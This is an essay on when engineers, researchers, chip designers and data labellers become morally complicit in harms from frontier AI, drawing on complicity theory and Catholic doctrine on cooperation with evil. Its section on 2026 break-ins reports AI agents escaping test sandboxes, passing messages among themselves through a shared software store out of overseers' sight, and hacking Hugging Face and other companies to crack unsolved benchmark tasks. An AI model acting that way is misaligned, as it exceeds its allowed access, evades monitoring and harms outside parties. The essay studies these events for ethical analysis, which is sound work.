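# When an engineer's work on a frontier AI project makes them complicit in its harms

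## Who does the work, and what harms are in question

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. All three depend on other firms for chips, computing and data. Hardly anyone in this industry will break into a bank's computers or order an air strike, but many have helped build something that other people can use for such purposes, and some have helped a company take risks with the safety of people who never agreed to them. Philosophers, theologians and lawyers have long argued about when this kind of help makes the helper blameworthy, a subject they call complicity.

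### What complicity is

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to, or taking part in, a wrong that someone else commits. The person or organization that commits the wrong is the principal wrongdoer, or principal. If a woman lends her brother a gun knowing that he plans to rob a shop, she is complicit in the robbery and he is the principal.

People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit. Lepora and Goodin call them co-principals and hold each of them fully responsible for the outcome. Two executives who agree to release a model they know to be dangerous are co-principals. The head of research who voted with them may be one too.

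Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, doubts that the line between principal and accomplice matters as much as lawyers suppose. Suppose a man asks a friend to kill an enemy and expects a 60 percent chance that the friend will do it. Now suppose he instead builds a killing machine that works 60 percent of the time. The enemy dies in both cases, and Bazargan-Forward finds the same basis for the man's liability in each, because he culpably caused a death, even though in the first case he did so through another person's choice. If that is right, an engineer cannot escape blame just because someone else freely took the last step. But the man in the example wants the death, and few engineers want the harm, so the argument applies to them only to the extent that knowledge or carelessness can substitute for intention.

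Causal contribution alone, however, is not enough for complicity. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, imagine a machine that kills a random stranger if one particular person ever takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If that person happens to breathe at that rate with no way of knowing about the machine, they cause a death but are not to blame for it. Lepora and Goodin require at least that the helper knew, or could and should have known, that the act could contribute to what someone else was doing and that what the other person was doing was wrong. The helper need not share the wrongdoer's purpose or take part in the deed, although sharing the purpose makes the helper's position worse.

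Their account treats blame as a matter of degree, and Reagle's summary of it, *What is complicity?*, puts the factors into a short formula. Knowledge of the contribution, knowledge of its wrongness and the size of the contribution each have a value, and if any is zero there is no complicity. A helper who knew and contributed but had no choice bears no blame. Blame is greatest for a helper who knew, acted freely, made an essential contribution and shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Nobody could fill in these numbers for a real engineer. The formula is useful mainly because it helps people avoid treating a large contribution as proof of knowledge, or knowledge as proof of a large contribution.

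The definition leaves two disputes open. The first is whether complicity requires a causal contribution. Lepora and Goodin require one that is at least potentially causal, so someone who merely pardons a past wrong is not complicit. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks that an intention to take part can be enough, and the definition's words "or taking part in" allow for that view. The second dispute is whether complicity can ever be the right choice. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, argues that acting as an accomplice is always blameworthy. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, hold that a complicit act stays wrong in itself but may still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. On their view, showing that an engineer is complicit does not show that the engineer should have refused the work.

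The moral question of complicity differs from the legal one. In English and American law, Bazargan-Forward explains, complicity is a way of becoming liable for someone else's crime, not a separate crime, and courts generally treat the accomplice like the principal. The accomplice's liability is derivative because it depends on the principal's guilt, but the accomplice incurs it through their own act. Vicarious liability, such as a commander's for subordinates, by contrast requires no wrongful act by the person who bears it.

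Lawyers also disagree about what state of mind an accomplice must have. The American judge Learned Hand held in 1938 that accomplices must want the crime to succeed, while other jurists think it enough that they know they are enabling it. An engineer who foresees misuse and regrets it would not be liable under Hand's test but might be under the other. Catholic moral theology similarly distinguishes formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongful intention, from material cooperation, in which the helper does not. Moral complicity also doesn't require a crime, and much of what critics hold against the AI industry is legal.

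### From chips to customers

Making a frontier model takes several industries. Chip firms design processors suited to AI computation, and data-centre operators house large numbers of them. The lab gathers large amounts of text, code and images. Contractors hire people to label data, which can mean writing sample answers, ranking a model's replies, or marking violent material so that a model can learn to recognise it.

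In pretraining, engineers run the data through the chips and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in artificial settings and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored highly. Safety training uses related methods to make the model decline dangerous requests. The lab then adds further safeguards around the finished model, such as classifiers, which are programs that scan requests and replies and block the prohibited ones. Before release, the lab's staff and outside evaluators test the model, often with those safeguards off, to learn what the model itself can do.

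The lab then sells access through an app or a programming interface, or adapts the model for a particular customer. Trusilo and Danks stress that developers design general models so that others can build on them. They cite a demonstration in which Palantir, a data-analysis company, combined a tuned version of an openly available language model with live battlefield data to suggest courses of action. They found no evidence that EleutherAI, which made the underlying model, designed it for use in conflict.

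Five workers from this chain will serve as test cases.

- The training engineer works at a frontier lab and makes large training runs more efficient, so that the same chips yield a stronger model.
- The safety researcher, at the same lab, trains models to refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for help with a weapon.
- The defence engineer adapts the lab's model for a military customer and knows who the customer is.
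- The chip designer works for a supplier, and the same chips go to many labs as well as to hospitals and weather services.
- The data labeller works for a contractor, perhaps without knowing which lab the labels are for.

The training engineer does capability work, which directly makes models more powerful, cheaper to train or faster to produce. The safety researcher does safety work, which is meant to make models behave as intended, detect dangerous behaviour or limit misuse. One person could do both within the same year, for the same employer and on the same model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning for a while to work on safeguards.

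### Four kinds of harm

The harms have different principal wrongdoers, and a worker may be close to one harm and have nothing to do with another.

When a user misuses a model, the principal is an outsider who uses a general tool to do harm, usually against the lab's rules. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google's investigators traced one such case to an attacker who was probably after money. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built an autonomous program there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The program stole thousands of credentials in under six hours and handled technical faults without an operator. Labs expect such misuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes a spying operation that misused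 the company's own model, acknowledges that criminals continually try to get round the company's safeguards.

Wrongful use by a customer is different because the lab has agreed to work with the customer. If a military uses an adapted model to pick targets unlawfully, the military is the principal wrongdoer, but the lab signed a contract with it, took its money and may have sent staff to help. The lab can then be an accomplice itself, and the defence engineer contributes to the military's act through the lab's involvement.

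Some wrongs happen before there is a model to misuse. If a contractor exploits data labellers, the labellers are the victims, the contractor is the principal wrongdoer, and a lab that knowingly buys the labels at the resulting price contributes to the wrong.

That leaves reckless development, in which the lab itself is the principal. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk with other people's interests. Negligence, which is milder, means failing to notice or guard against a risk one ought to have noticed. The gravest version of reckless development is loss of control, in which a model acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it in time. Discussion of that danger relied heavily on thought experiments and laboratory tests until 2026, when the labs began to disclose break-ins.

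### The break-ins of 2026

The most serious incident began inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was training models for internal research on isolated virtual computers, many of them without internet access. On 12 May an agent, a running copy of a model that works on a task by itself, left a note for other agents in a software store they could all reach. Agents then began using the store to exchange messages. By 26 May an agent had also found a way to reach the internet through it. Heavy use by the agents brought the store down on 4 July. Security staff blocked one route and rebuilt the store, and testing resumed.

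Within days the agents had rebuilt the message board and were back online. They were working on a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and nearly all the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Some agents went looking for answers in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run code on dozens of its servers and take a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July.

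Anthropic then searched its own records. It found three incidents in 141,006 test runs and disclosed them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened in test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one run, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour.

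Other companies reported similar incidents. Meta said in a statement that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service, again after a misconfiguration by Irregular (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed another case at Irregular. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during an Irregular test. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the others, and that it stopped once it had identified the companies as real. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, but in circumstances unlike Irregular's. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters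 disabled so that its staff can see what the models are capable of.

### Accident and fault

Complicity requires a principal wrong. Lepora and Goodin start from situations in which there is a wrongful principal action, and only then ask how other people's acts relate to it. Harm alone is not enough. If a bridge collapses in an earthquake that no competent engineer could have planned for, people die but nobody has wronged them, so the steelworker who made the girders has nothing to be complicit in. The steelworker may grieve, and may owe help with the repairs, without being to blame.

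One OpenAI agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, but whether an AI model can bear blame, and so count as a principal, is unsettled at best. If it cannot, a model that carries out a break-in is more like the killing machine in Bazargan-Forward's example than the obliging friend. We then have to look for a principal among the people who built the model, tested it and decided how closely to watch it.

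Some of the evidence suggests that these incidents were accidents, but OpenAI's record weakens that case. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. Anthropic's staff did not know that the connection at Irregular was open, and in July the company called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. However, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of its significance. OpenAI also had monitors that read the models' reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signs.

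Anthropic became more critical of its own conduct over the summer. On 31 August it described a failure of operational security and admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence. On 9 September it reported a fourth break-in and corrected its July account, having found that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation. It also found what it called recklessness in the models, a readiness to do harm to finish a task, and its checks before release had not warned of anything so severe. Whether the company itself was reckless is a separate question that cannot be settled from its July statement, which was written in the spirit of a "blameless postmortem", an engineering custom of looking for causes without assigning guilt. Fault may also lie partly with Irregular. A source told Sabin's outlet, Axios, that the labs and the firm had not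 fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for the tests.

On this evidence, negligence seems more likely than pure accident, at least at OpenAI after late May. That does not make everyone who worked on the models complicit. If the wrong was running dangerous tests without adequate monitoring, the people who contributed to it are those who planned the tests, left the monitors off or failed to pass on the warning. The training engineer contributed to the model, and so to the harm, but not necessarily to that decision. But the wrong might be larger, and lie in building such models at all at the present speed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, alleged something close to this. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported posts in which he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". If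 he is right, the training engineer's daily work contributes directly to the wrong, and the chip designer's may contribute distantly.

What counts as an accident also changes over time. Trusilo and Danks ask what people could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they foresaw it. OpenAI has called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", and a lab that repeated such tests with the same defences could hardly claim to be surprised.

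## The doctrine of formal and material cooperation

Thousands of people may help a company do wrong, from the directors' advisers to the night cleaner, and they can hardly all be to blame in the same way. Catholic moral theologians have studied this problem for centuries under the name "cooperation with evil", and they have the most detailed method for distinguishing kinds of help.

The method began in the confessional, where a locksmith who had opened a safe at gunpoint, or a secretary who had typed a letter betraying someone's secret, might ask whether they had sinned. *Cooperation with Evil Reconsidered* (Rubio, 2017) traces the tradition from priests' need to answer such questions to the manuals of moral theology that dominated American seminaries in the twentieth century. In *Appropriation of Evil*, Kaveny (2000) describes the typical cooperator as a subordinate contributor to a plan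 that someone else designs and controls. The case of Bonnie and Clyde, who robbed banks as a team, is easy to judge.

"Evil" here means moral wrong, and the theologians take Catholic teaching about what is wrong for granted, so many of their examples concern abortion or contraception. Readers who disagree with that teaching can still use the method. In *Further Clarity on Co-operation and Morality*, Oderberg (2017) asks how much a person may help with an act that they sincerely believe is wrong. A pacifist could ask the same about work for an army. Oderberg holds that the principles are mostly common sense and don't depend on their religious origin.

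### Liguori and the servant's ladder

In March 1679, under Pope Innocent XI, the Vatican's doctrinal court, the Holy Office, condemned 65 propositions about morals. It was targeting laxism, the readiness to excuse conduct if even a slightly probable opinion allowed it. Proposition 51 (reprinted in *Denzinger*, a collection of Church documents) concerns a servant who knows that his master is climbing through a window to rape a young woman, and who helps by lending his shoulders, carrying a ladder or opening a door. The proposition claimed that the servant commits no mortal sin (the gravest kind) if he acts from fear of considerable harm, such as ill-treatment, angry looks or dismissal.

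The condemnation rejected only the claim that such fears excuse this kind of help. It left open whether carrying a ladder for a rapist is wrong in itself, and whether a servant may do it under threat of death.

Alphonsus Liguori (1696–1787), an Italian bishop, later drew the distinction that nearly all the manuals adopted. *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others’ Wrongdoing* (Grisez, 1997) gives Liguori's text in Latin and English. Formal cooperation "concurs in the bad will of the other" and is always a sin. Material cooperation concurs only in the other's bad action, which the helper does not intend. It is permissible if the helper's act is good or indifferent in itself and the helper has a just reason for it. The reason must be proportionate to the gravity of the other person's sin and to the closeness of the help.

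Under the formula, the servant's cooperation can be material, since carrying a ladder is not wrong in itself and he may detest what his master is about to do. But rape is among the gravest wrongs, the ladder takes the rapist to the window, and avoiding a scowl or the loss of a position is nowhere near reason enough to help. The formula therefore fairly clearly supports the verdict of 1679, without assuming that the servant wants the rape.

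Cooperation under threat of death is a harder case, and theologians went on arguing about it for centuries. Liguori spent "great effort" on it, and many people believe he settled it. Cummings, whose book *The Servant and the Ladder* follows the debate from the seventeenth century to the twentieth, concludes that neither Liguori nor anyone else has dealt with it satisfactorily.

### How the theologians classify help

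The clearest example of a formal cooperator is a neighbour who wants a family robbed and so tells a burglar when they will be away. This kind of formal cooperation is called explicit. A helper can cooperate formally without sharing the wrongdoer's motive. In one of Grisez's examples, a gang boss wants to burn down a rival's warehouse out of revenge, and a man who works there tells her when the most flammable goods will arrive because he enjoys watching large fires. Both intend the fire, though for different reasons. The helper also does not have to think the act is wrong. Oderberg points out that people who approve of a wrong usually believe something justifies it.

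Formal cooperation is implicit when the helper denies intending the wrong but the help makes no sense without that intention. *Cooperation with Evil* (2022), from the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic institute in Oxford, gives the example of a midwife who assists at an abortion and tells herself that she is only passing instruments to keep her job. Some theologians deny that implicit formal cooperation exists.

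A bus driver who knows that some passengers will do harm when they get off cooperates only materially, as does a grocer who sells food to a glutton. Grisez thinks it is virtually impossible to live without cooperating materially. The same outward behaviour can be formal cooperation for one person and material cooperation for another. Grisez imagines two police officers ordered to keep anti-abortion campaigners away from women entering a clinic. One has invested in the clinic and wants the abortions to go ahead, which makes the cooperation formal. The other cooperates only materially, because she obeys just to keep her job.

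Material cooperation is immediate if the helper takes part in the wrongful act itself. A bank clerk who fills robbers' bags with cash at gunpoint is an immediate cooperator, because moving the money is part of the robbery. Material cooperation is mediate if the helper supplies something that the wrongdoer then uses, or sets up conditions for the act. A taxi driver who knowingly takes a customer to a brothel is a mediate cooperator.

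Theologians disagree about how bad immediate cooperation is. Most of the manuals condemned it except under duress because, as Kaveny notes, an onlooker usually could not tell it from formal cooperation. Oderberg rules it out altogether, since a man who joins in a gang rape out of fear has still taken part in a rape. Grisez would excuse the bank clerk, arguing that under threat of death the clerk is choosing only to do what the robbers demand in order to stay alive, not to defraud the bank.

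Mediate cooperation is proximate or remote, depending on how close the help is to the wrongful act. Kaveny measures closeness in time, place and the chain of causes. Oderberg treats it as relative. If an operation is morally wrong, handing the surgeon an instrument is more proximate than giving the anaesthetic, which is more proximate than serving the patient a meal beforehand.

Finally, help is necessary if the wrongdoer cannot succeed without it, and contingent if the wrongdoer will succeed anyway. Someone who gives a fraudster a password that nobody else knows cooperates necessarily. If the fraudster could easily have got the password elsewhere, the cooperation is contingent. Oderberg calls these two kinds of cooperation "indispensable" and "dispensable".

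### When material cooperation is permissible

Oderberg presents the test as a case of double effect, the principle that governs acts with both a good and a bad result. For a helper, the test has four conditions.

- The helper's act is not wrong in itself. Driving a car or handing over keys passes, and torturing someone does not.
- The helper foresees the wrong but does not intend it.
- The good that the helper hopes for does not come from the wrong. Oderberg's Tom fails here. He dislikes people-trafficking but lends a trafficker money for a boat, on the promise of double repayment out of the proceeds.
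- The helper has a proportionate reason, meaning one weighty enough to justify the help.

Most of the difficulty lies in the last condition. The reason for helping must be weightier when the wrong is graver, or when the help is closer to the wrong or harder to replace. Oderberg illustrates the extremes with two cases. A gang member is not permitted to supply an essential weapon for a murder just because he would lose a little face by refusing. A council employee is permitted to find someone to mend a shredder, which her boss wants for destroying evidence of a petty bureaucratic offence, when she would otherwise lose her job and several colleagues could have made the call instead.

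The factors can vary between tasks in a single job. Two Scottish midwives, whose case reached the UK Supreme Court in 2014, objected to supervising and supporting staff who carried out abortions. Taking their belief about abortion as given, Oderberg suggests that arranging the night shift was remote and dispensable, since a ward needs shifts whatever happens on it and almost anyone can draw up a rota. The threat of losing their jobs would have been reason enough to do it. But booking in a patient sets a particular abortion in motion, and he doubts that anything short of a threat to the midwives' own lives would have justified it.

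The factors can also conflict. The owners of Hobby Lobby, an American company, objected to a legal requirement that their staff insurance cover contraceptives they believed destroyed embryos. Oderberg counts the employees' ability to get the contraceptives in other ways in favour of complying. He counts two factors against it, the gravity of the wrong as the owners saw it and the closeness of an employer who pays for one identifiable thing rather than into a general fund. He concludes that even fines large enough to close the business would not have justified compliance. Someone who put more weight on the free choices that the doctor and the employee make between the employer's payment and the use of the contraceptive could apply the same test and reach the opposite answer.

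Grisez thinks Liguori's formula leaves out too much. In his view, the helper must weigh the reason for acting against all the reasons not to, including effects on people other than the victims. He also thinks regular cooperation changes the helper. In one example, Helen, a secretary, types letters that she knows contain some lies. Her typing may be permissible. But she wants to advance her career, so she begins to suggest improvements, and when one of them makes a lie more convincing, she is cooperating formally. Alternatively, she learns that a criminal syndicate owns the firm and depends on those lies, and her original reason for typing the letters no longer justifies it. By then she has had several pay rises and finds it hard to leave.

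The helper's alternatives also matter. A man of sixty who cannot otherwise support his family has a stronger reason to stay in a job that contributes to his employer's fraud than a man who could afford to retire or a programmer who could easily find honest work. Grisez also considers the case for refusing stronger if refusal would probably prevent the wrong or greatly reduce the damage.

### Scandal, and the Vatican on vaccines

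Helpers may also lead others to do wrong by their example, which theologians call scandal. In Kaveny's definition, an act causes scandal if it makes those who witness it more likely to do wrong themselves. Oderberg's earlier essay *The Ethics of Co-operation in Wrongdoing* (2004, reprinted 2022) distinguishes scandal from cooperation, which is assisting with the wrong. Someone who gives scandal strengthens the wrongdoer's resolve or sets others a bad example by seeming to approve.

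One act can both assist in a wrong and lead others to assist in it. Grisez describes junior doctors who must assist with procedures they think wrong or give up their careers. Keeping their careers might be a strong enough reason to assist. But other hospital staff, who would lose little by refusing, may follow their example, and Grisez thinks this might be enough to oblige the doctors to refuse. This conclusion is severe because it makes what the doctors may do depend partly on other people's weakness. It also means that a respected person may bear more blame than an obscure one for identical work.

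The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Moral Reflections On Vaccines Prepared From Cells Derived From Aborted Human Foetuses* (2005) applies the concept of scandal and most of the other distinctions. The Academy, a Vatican body, was replying to an American campaigner who had asked about parents' right to refuse such vaccines for their children. Manufacturers grew several vaccines, including the one against rubella, in cell lines that scientists had developed from two foetuses aborted some forty years earlier. Rubella is usually mild in children but devastating to a foetus. A 1964 epidemic in the United States caused about 20,000 cases of congenital rubella and the deaths of 2,100 newborns.

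The academy held that producing and marketing the vaccines was wrong in principle because it could encourage further abortions, though the people involved might bear different degrees of responsibility. Parents and doctors who used the vaccines cooperated with the original abortions only materially and very remotely. Parents could use them temporarily if no alternative existed and children or pregnant women faced considerable danger, but they still had a duty to press governments and manufacturers for alternatives. The academy warned against reading this permission as approval of the vaccines' production. According to *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives*, the Vatican's doctrinal office took the same position on vaccines linked to abortion during the Covid pandemic.

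The academy also distinguished between active and passive cooperation. People cooperate passively if they fail to denounce or prevent a wrong they have a duty to oppose. Manufacturers who said nothing against the original abortions and did not look for another method would be guilty of passive cooperation, even if they had no part in the abortions.

The analysis is strained where it treats the use of such a vaccine as cooperation in the original abortion, because nobody can help with an act that took place forty years ago. Kaveny had argued five years earlier that using the results of someone else's past wrong is a separate problem, which she called appropriation of evil, and that theologians distort it when they analyze it using the categories of cooperation. Parents who buy the vaccine can cooperate with a continuing trade, but they can only appropriate the results of the original abortion.

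### Does choosing the means amount to intending the wrong?

Formal cooperation is always wrong and material cooperation often isn't, so the boundary between them matters a great deal. Everyone counts a helper who wants the wrong to happen as a formal cooperator, but people disagree about helpers who would rather it didn't happen yet choose to do what the wrongdoer's plan requires.

Grisez thinks people can cooperate formally in something they abhor. In his example, Christine manages a staffing agency and wants a contract with a company that expects some of the "hostesses" to provide sex. She finds this repugnant, so she arranges for an escort service to supply them and only passes on the bills and payments. But she will lose the contract unless the escort service does its part, so she intends that part as a means. EWTN's *Co-operation In Evil* generalizes this to say that people cooperate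 intentionally if another person's wrongdoing is the means by which their own project succeeds. Oderberg also forbids Tom's loan in the case of the trafficker's boat, but he classes it as material cooperation and forbids it because the benefit comes from the wrong.

The distinction between formal and material cooperation matters more when the helper gains nothing from the wrong itself. A midwife who assists at an abortion for her salary would presumably be paid even if the doctor called off the operation. The Anscombe Centre still considers her a formal cooperator because she intends, however reluctantly, to help the doctor perform the abortion by passing the right instruments at the right time.

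In 1994 the American Catholic bishops offered a more general rule, which Grisez quotes at length. Under it, a helper who denies sharing the wrongdoer's intention is still engaged in implicit formal cooperation if nothing else can distinguish the helper's action from the wrongdoer's. Thomistica's *Some Simple Mistakes about Formal Cooperation* (2012) adds that acts have a public meaning, so someone who goes to a party knowing what it will mean to shake a certain man's hand cannot shake it and claim to be privately indifferent.

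Grisez rejects the bishops' category of implicit formal cooperation. He argues that people are conscious of their own intentions, even if they describe them badly or lie about them, and that "implicit" can only refer to what an observer infers. He also argues that the bishops contradict themselves by equating immediate material cooperation without duress with implicit formal cooperation, since the same helper would then both share and not share the wrongdoer's intention. On his own account, Helen's typing is immediate cooperation because it is part of the lying, but it remains material until she starts trying to make the lies work.

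Other Catholic writers also want to keep the formal category narrow. Thomistica's *The Dubious Guidance of the New Natural Law Theorists on "Formal Cooperation"* criticises the school that Grisez founded with the Oxford philosopher John Finnis and others. It argues that help is formal cooperation only if it is given in order to enable the wrong, and that certainty about misuse is not enough. A college president who provides contraceptive insurance because the law requires it is therefore not cooperating formally, since the aim is to comply with the law.

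Liguori's own text can support an even narrower view. In a passage on theft, he wrote that a helper formally shares in the thief's sin only by positively influencing the thief's bad will. The scholar Roger Roy took this as a condition for all formal cooperation. Grisez replies that it cannot be, because someone who supplies a determined thief with a tool in return for a share of the proceeds intends the theft without having to persuade the thief.

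A narrow view of what helpers intend lets them describe their work in a way that leaves out the wrong. The servant could say that he merely carries ladders. But a broad view risks condemning the bank clerk, whose movements at gunpoint fit the robbers' plan exactly. It helps to ask what would count as failure for the helper. If the master changes his mind at the foot of the ladder, the servant has lost nothing, but Christine loses her contract if the escorts refuse. The midwife remains a hard case, because her pay doesn't depend on the abortion but doing her job well means helping it succeed.

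### Is closeness more than causal contribution?

A sceptic may suspect that "closeness" is only a metaphor for how much the helper contributed to the result. Some of the doubt comes from within the tradition. Grisez notes that the theologians who wrote the manuals never agreed on how to tell proximate from remote cooperation, and he denies that closeness matters morally in itself. He points out that Jesus, in carrying his cross, took an immediate part in the injustice of his own execution and did nothing wrong. Grisez thinks closeness matters only because it tends to go with other things, such as a greater risk of corrupting the helper or giving scandal.

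Oderberg concedes that closeness is largely causal. He imagines a man who sets up a roadblock, weeks in advance and far away, so that a terrorist can plant a bomb. The man's help is still highly proximate, because few significant steps separate it from the explosion. But counting steps does not measure how much the help contributes. A hospital could perform no operations without its electricity company, yet the company is remote from each operation. A second lookout's help can be close to a burglary even if it makes no difference to the result.

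The Anscombe Centre judges closeness by the process that links an act to a wrong, not by physical distance. A dealer who sells arms to a government that habitually fights unjust wars is close to those wars, even from another continent. A firm is much further away if its metal also has civilian uses and reaches the arms maker through third parties. Barrera explains the traditional view that a helper's act may be the occasion of a wrong without being its cause, because other people use the act for their own purposes.

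The sceptic is therefore right that the word is a metaphor, but it covers several facts: the size of a contribution, how many free decisions come between the help and the wrong, and how specifically the help serves that wrong rather than some innocent purpose. People who dislike the metaphor can ask about those facts directly, though the answers may not always agree or fit on a single scale.

### Does proportionate reason let consequentialism in?

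If a good enough reason can justify helping a wrongdoer, the doctrine may seem to be a form of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Some Catholic theologians, known as proportionalists, did move toward consequentialism. They argued that if a proportionate reason can justify accepting a bad side effect, it can also justify exceptions to disputed moral rules, such as the ban on contraception.

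The main reply is that the weighing starts only once the other conditions are met. A consequentialist could in principle approve of joining in a rape if that were the only way to prevent two others. Under Liguori's test, no benefit could justify it, because the helper's own act would be wrong in itself.

Grisez adds that the helper compares the strength of the argument for acting with that of the argument for refusing, rather than adding up good and bad results. Adding them up would need a common unit for a child's health, a worker's livelihood and a friend's trust, and no such unit exists. The number of victims still matters, since more victims make a stronger argument for refusing. Oderberg, however, accepts that someone might use a consequentialist calculation for this one condition, though he prefers the traditional method and thinks a consequentialist would reject the doctrine as a whole.

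These replies rebut the charge, but if there is no unit, nobody can check the answer, and two conscientious people may weigh the same job differently. Grisez tries to make up for this with tests of the helper's honesty. One is the Golden Rule, which the helper applies separately to each group the help would affect. Another is to look for motives disguised as reasons. He describes a woman who wonders whether she must give up a job that involves her in her employer's serious wrongdoing. She realises that she wants to stay partly for the company of two colleagues, and that she could still see them if she worked somewhere else. For those who remain in doubt, Grisez recommends the course with which their "better, Christian self" feels comfortable, which offers little help to people who are not Christian. Oderberg advises playing safe, and where the wrong is serious he leans towards refusing even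 if the reasons on each side seem equally strong.

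## The doctrine applied to lab staff and suppliers

The servant of 1679 knew which window the ladder was for, but an engineer who helps to train a general-purpose model cannot know whether a given user will plan lessons with it or steal passwords. "Closeness" depends partly on how specifically the help serves the wrong, and that specificity is almost absent for the people who build the basic model. It returns for anyone who adapts the model to a particular customer.

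A lab keeps more control over its product than most toolmakers do. A hardware shop's part in a burglary ends when it sells the crowbar. A lab that offers its model through an app or a programming interface runs the model on computers it controls. Those computers produce every reply while a user's crime is going on, and staff can watch for abuse and cut the user off. This control brings the company and its monitoring staff closer to misuse, but it hardly affects an engineer whose part in the training ended months earlier. If the lab instead publishes the model's internal numbers for anyone to download, it gives up the power to cut users off, so its staff need to be surer beforehand that the release is justified.

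How close a worker stands to a wrong depends on the wrong as much as on the job.

| | Misuse by a user | Wrongful use by a customer | Exploitation in production | Reckless development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | Remote | Remote | Usually remote | Immediate, if the training itself is reckless |
| Safety researcher | Remote | Remote, unless removing refusals for the customer | Proximate, if ordering the labels | Disputed |
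| Defence engineer | Very remote | Proximate | Usually remote | Remote |
| Chip designer | Very remote | Very remote | Very remote | Remote |
| Data labeller | Very remote | Very remote | Victim | Remote |

### The five workers

The training engineer wants to get a stronger model from the same chips. That aim doesn't depend on criminals using the model, so any cooperation in misuse is material. It is also remote, because other people decide whether to release the model, what safeguards to add and how to use it. Nor was the engineer's contribution necessary to the attacker who stole thousands of credentials with the help of an AI coding chatbot, since the attacker could probably have done the same with a slightly weaker one. Earning a living and the good that honest users do with the model together justify this kind of help, as long as the lab makes a serious effort to stop abuse. They would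 not justify it if the engineer learned that the lab was about to release, without working safeguards, a model that could help amateurs build a biological weapon.

The doctrine treats the same engineer differently when the wrong is reckless development. If Coxon is right that the labs are gambling with people's lives, then training ever stronger models at the present pace is itself wrong, and the engineer's job is to speed it up. That work is immediate cooperation, and it may even be formal. Reckless people are at fault for being willing to go ahead despite an unjustified risk, even though they don't want a disaster. An engineer who wants the lab to go ahead shares that willingness, however much they dread the outcome. On Oderberg's view, sincerely believing that the risk is worth taking would not make the cooperation material.

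An engineer who argues for slowing down, and would be glad if the lab did, cooperates only materially. But the usual excuse for immediate cooperation is duress, and an engineer whom other companies would gladly hire is hardly under duress. A high salary would not be a proportionate reason to cooperate. All of this depends on Coxon's premise that the risk is unreasonable, because otherwise there is no wrong to cooperate in.

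The safety researcher intends to prevent misuse. The work may still assist misuse slightly, because a model that refuses the worst requests is easier to sell, and some buyers will misuse what it still does. Preventing even a few attacks is ample reason to accept that. But a researcher can use the same skills to remove refusals. Suppose a military customer complains that the model won't discuss explosives, and the lab asks the researcher to remove that refusal from the customer's copy. The researcher would then be enabling a particular kind of act for a particular client, and would be about as close to that client's wrongs as the defence engineer is. If few colleagues know how the refusals work, the researcher's help is also hard to replace, so it needs a stronger reason.

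If the lab itself is reckless, the safety researcher's position is easier to defend than the training engineer's, because slowing down would not defeat the purpose of safety work. The researcher's cooperation is therefore material at most, though people dispute whether safety work reduces the danger or helps the lab to go on creating it.

The defence engineer's complicity depends largely on the task. A version of the model that translates manuals and schedules repairs keeps an army running much as the midwives' rota keeps a ward running, and the engineer needs only a modest reason to build it. A version that ranks targets serves one kind of act, the strike, and few steps separate the ranking from that act. An engineer who builds it intends officers to use it to strike targets. If the engineer knows that the war is unjust, those strikes are still the purpose of the work, and regretting them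 does not make the cooperation material.

Even in a just war, an army that mostly strikes lawful targets may kill some civilians through carelessness. An engineer who works on the military version does not intend those deaths, so the cooperation in them is material, but it is also proximate. Justifying it takes a reason as serious as the lives at risk. Defending a country against attack could be such a reason, but the lab's wish to please a government could not. The same engineer is further than almost anyone else at the lab from a theft committed through the public app, because the military version never reaches the public.

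A chip designer's work can be necessary to a misuse of AI without being close to it. Labs cannot train frontier models without advanced processors, but the designer, who wants to make a faster chip, is as remote from a particular misuse as the electricity company is from a particular operation. Ordinary wages and the chips' use in hospitals are therefore enough to justify the work. The designer is closer if the firm tailors a processor to one lab's training runs or to a weapon. Sales executives who decide which lab gets scarce chips are closer than the designer, because they choose the recipient and can find out what it is doing.

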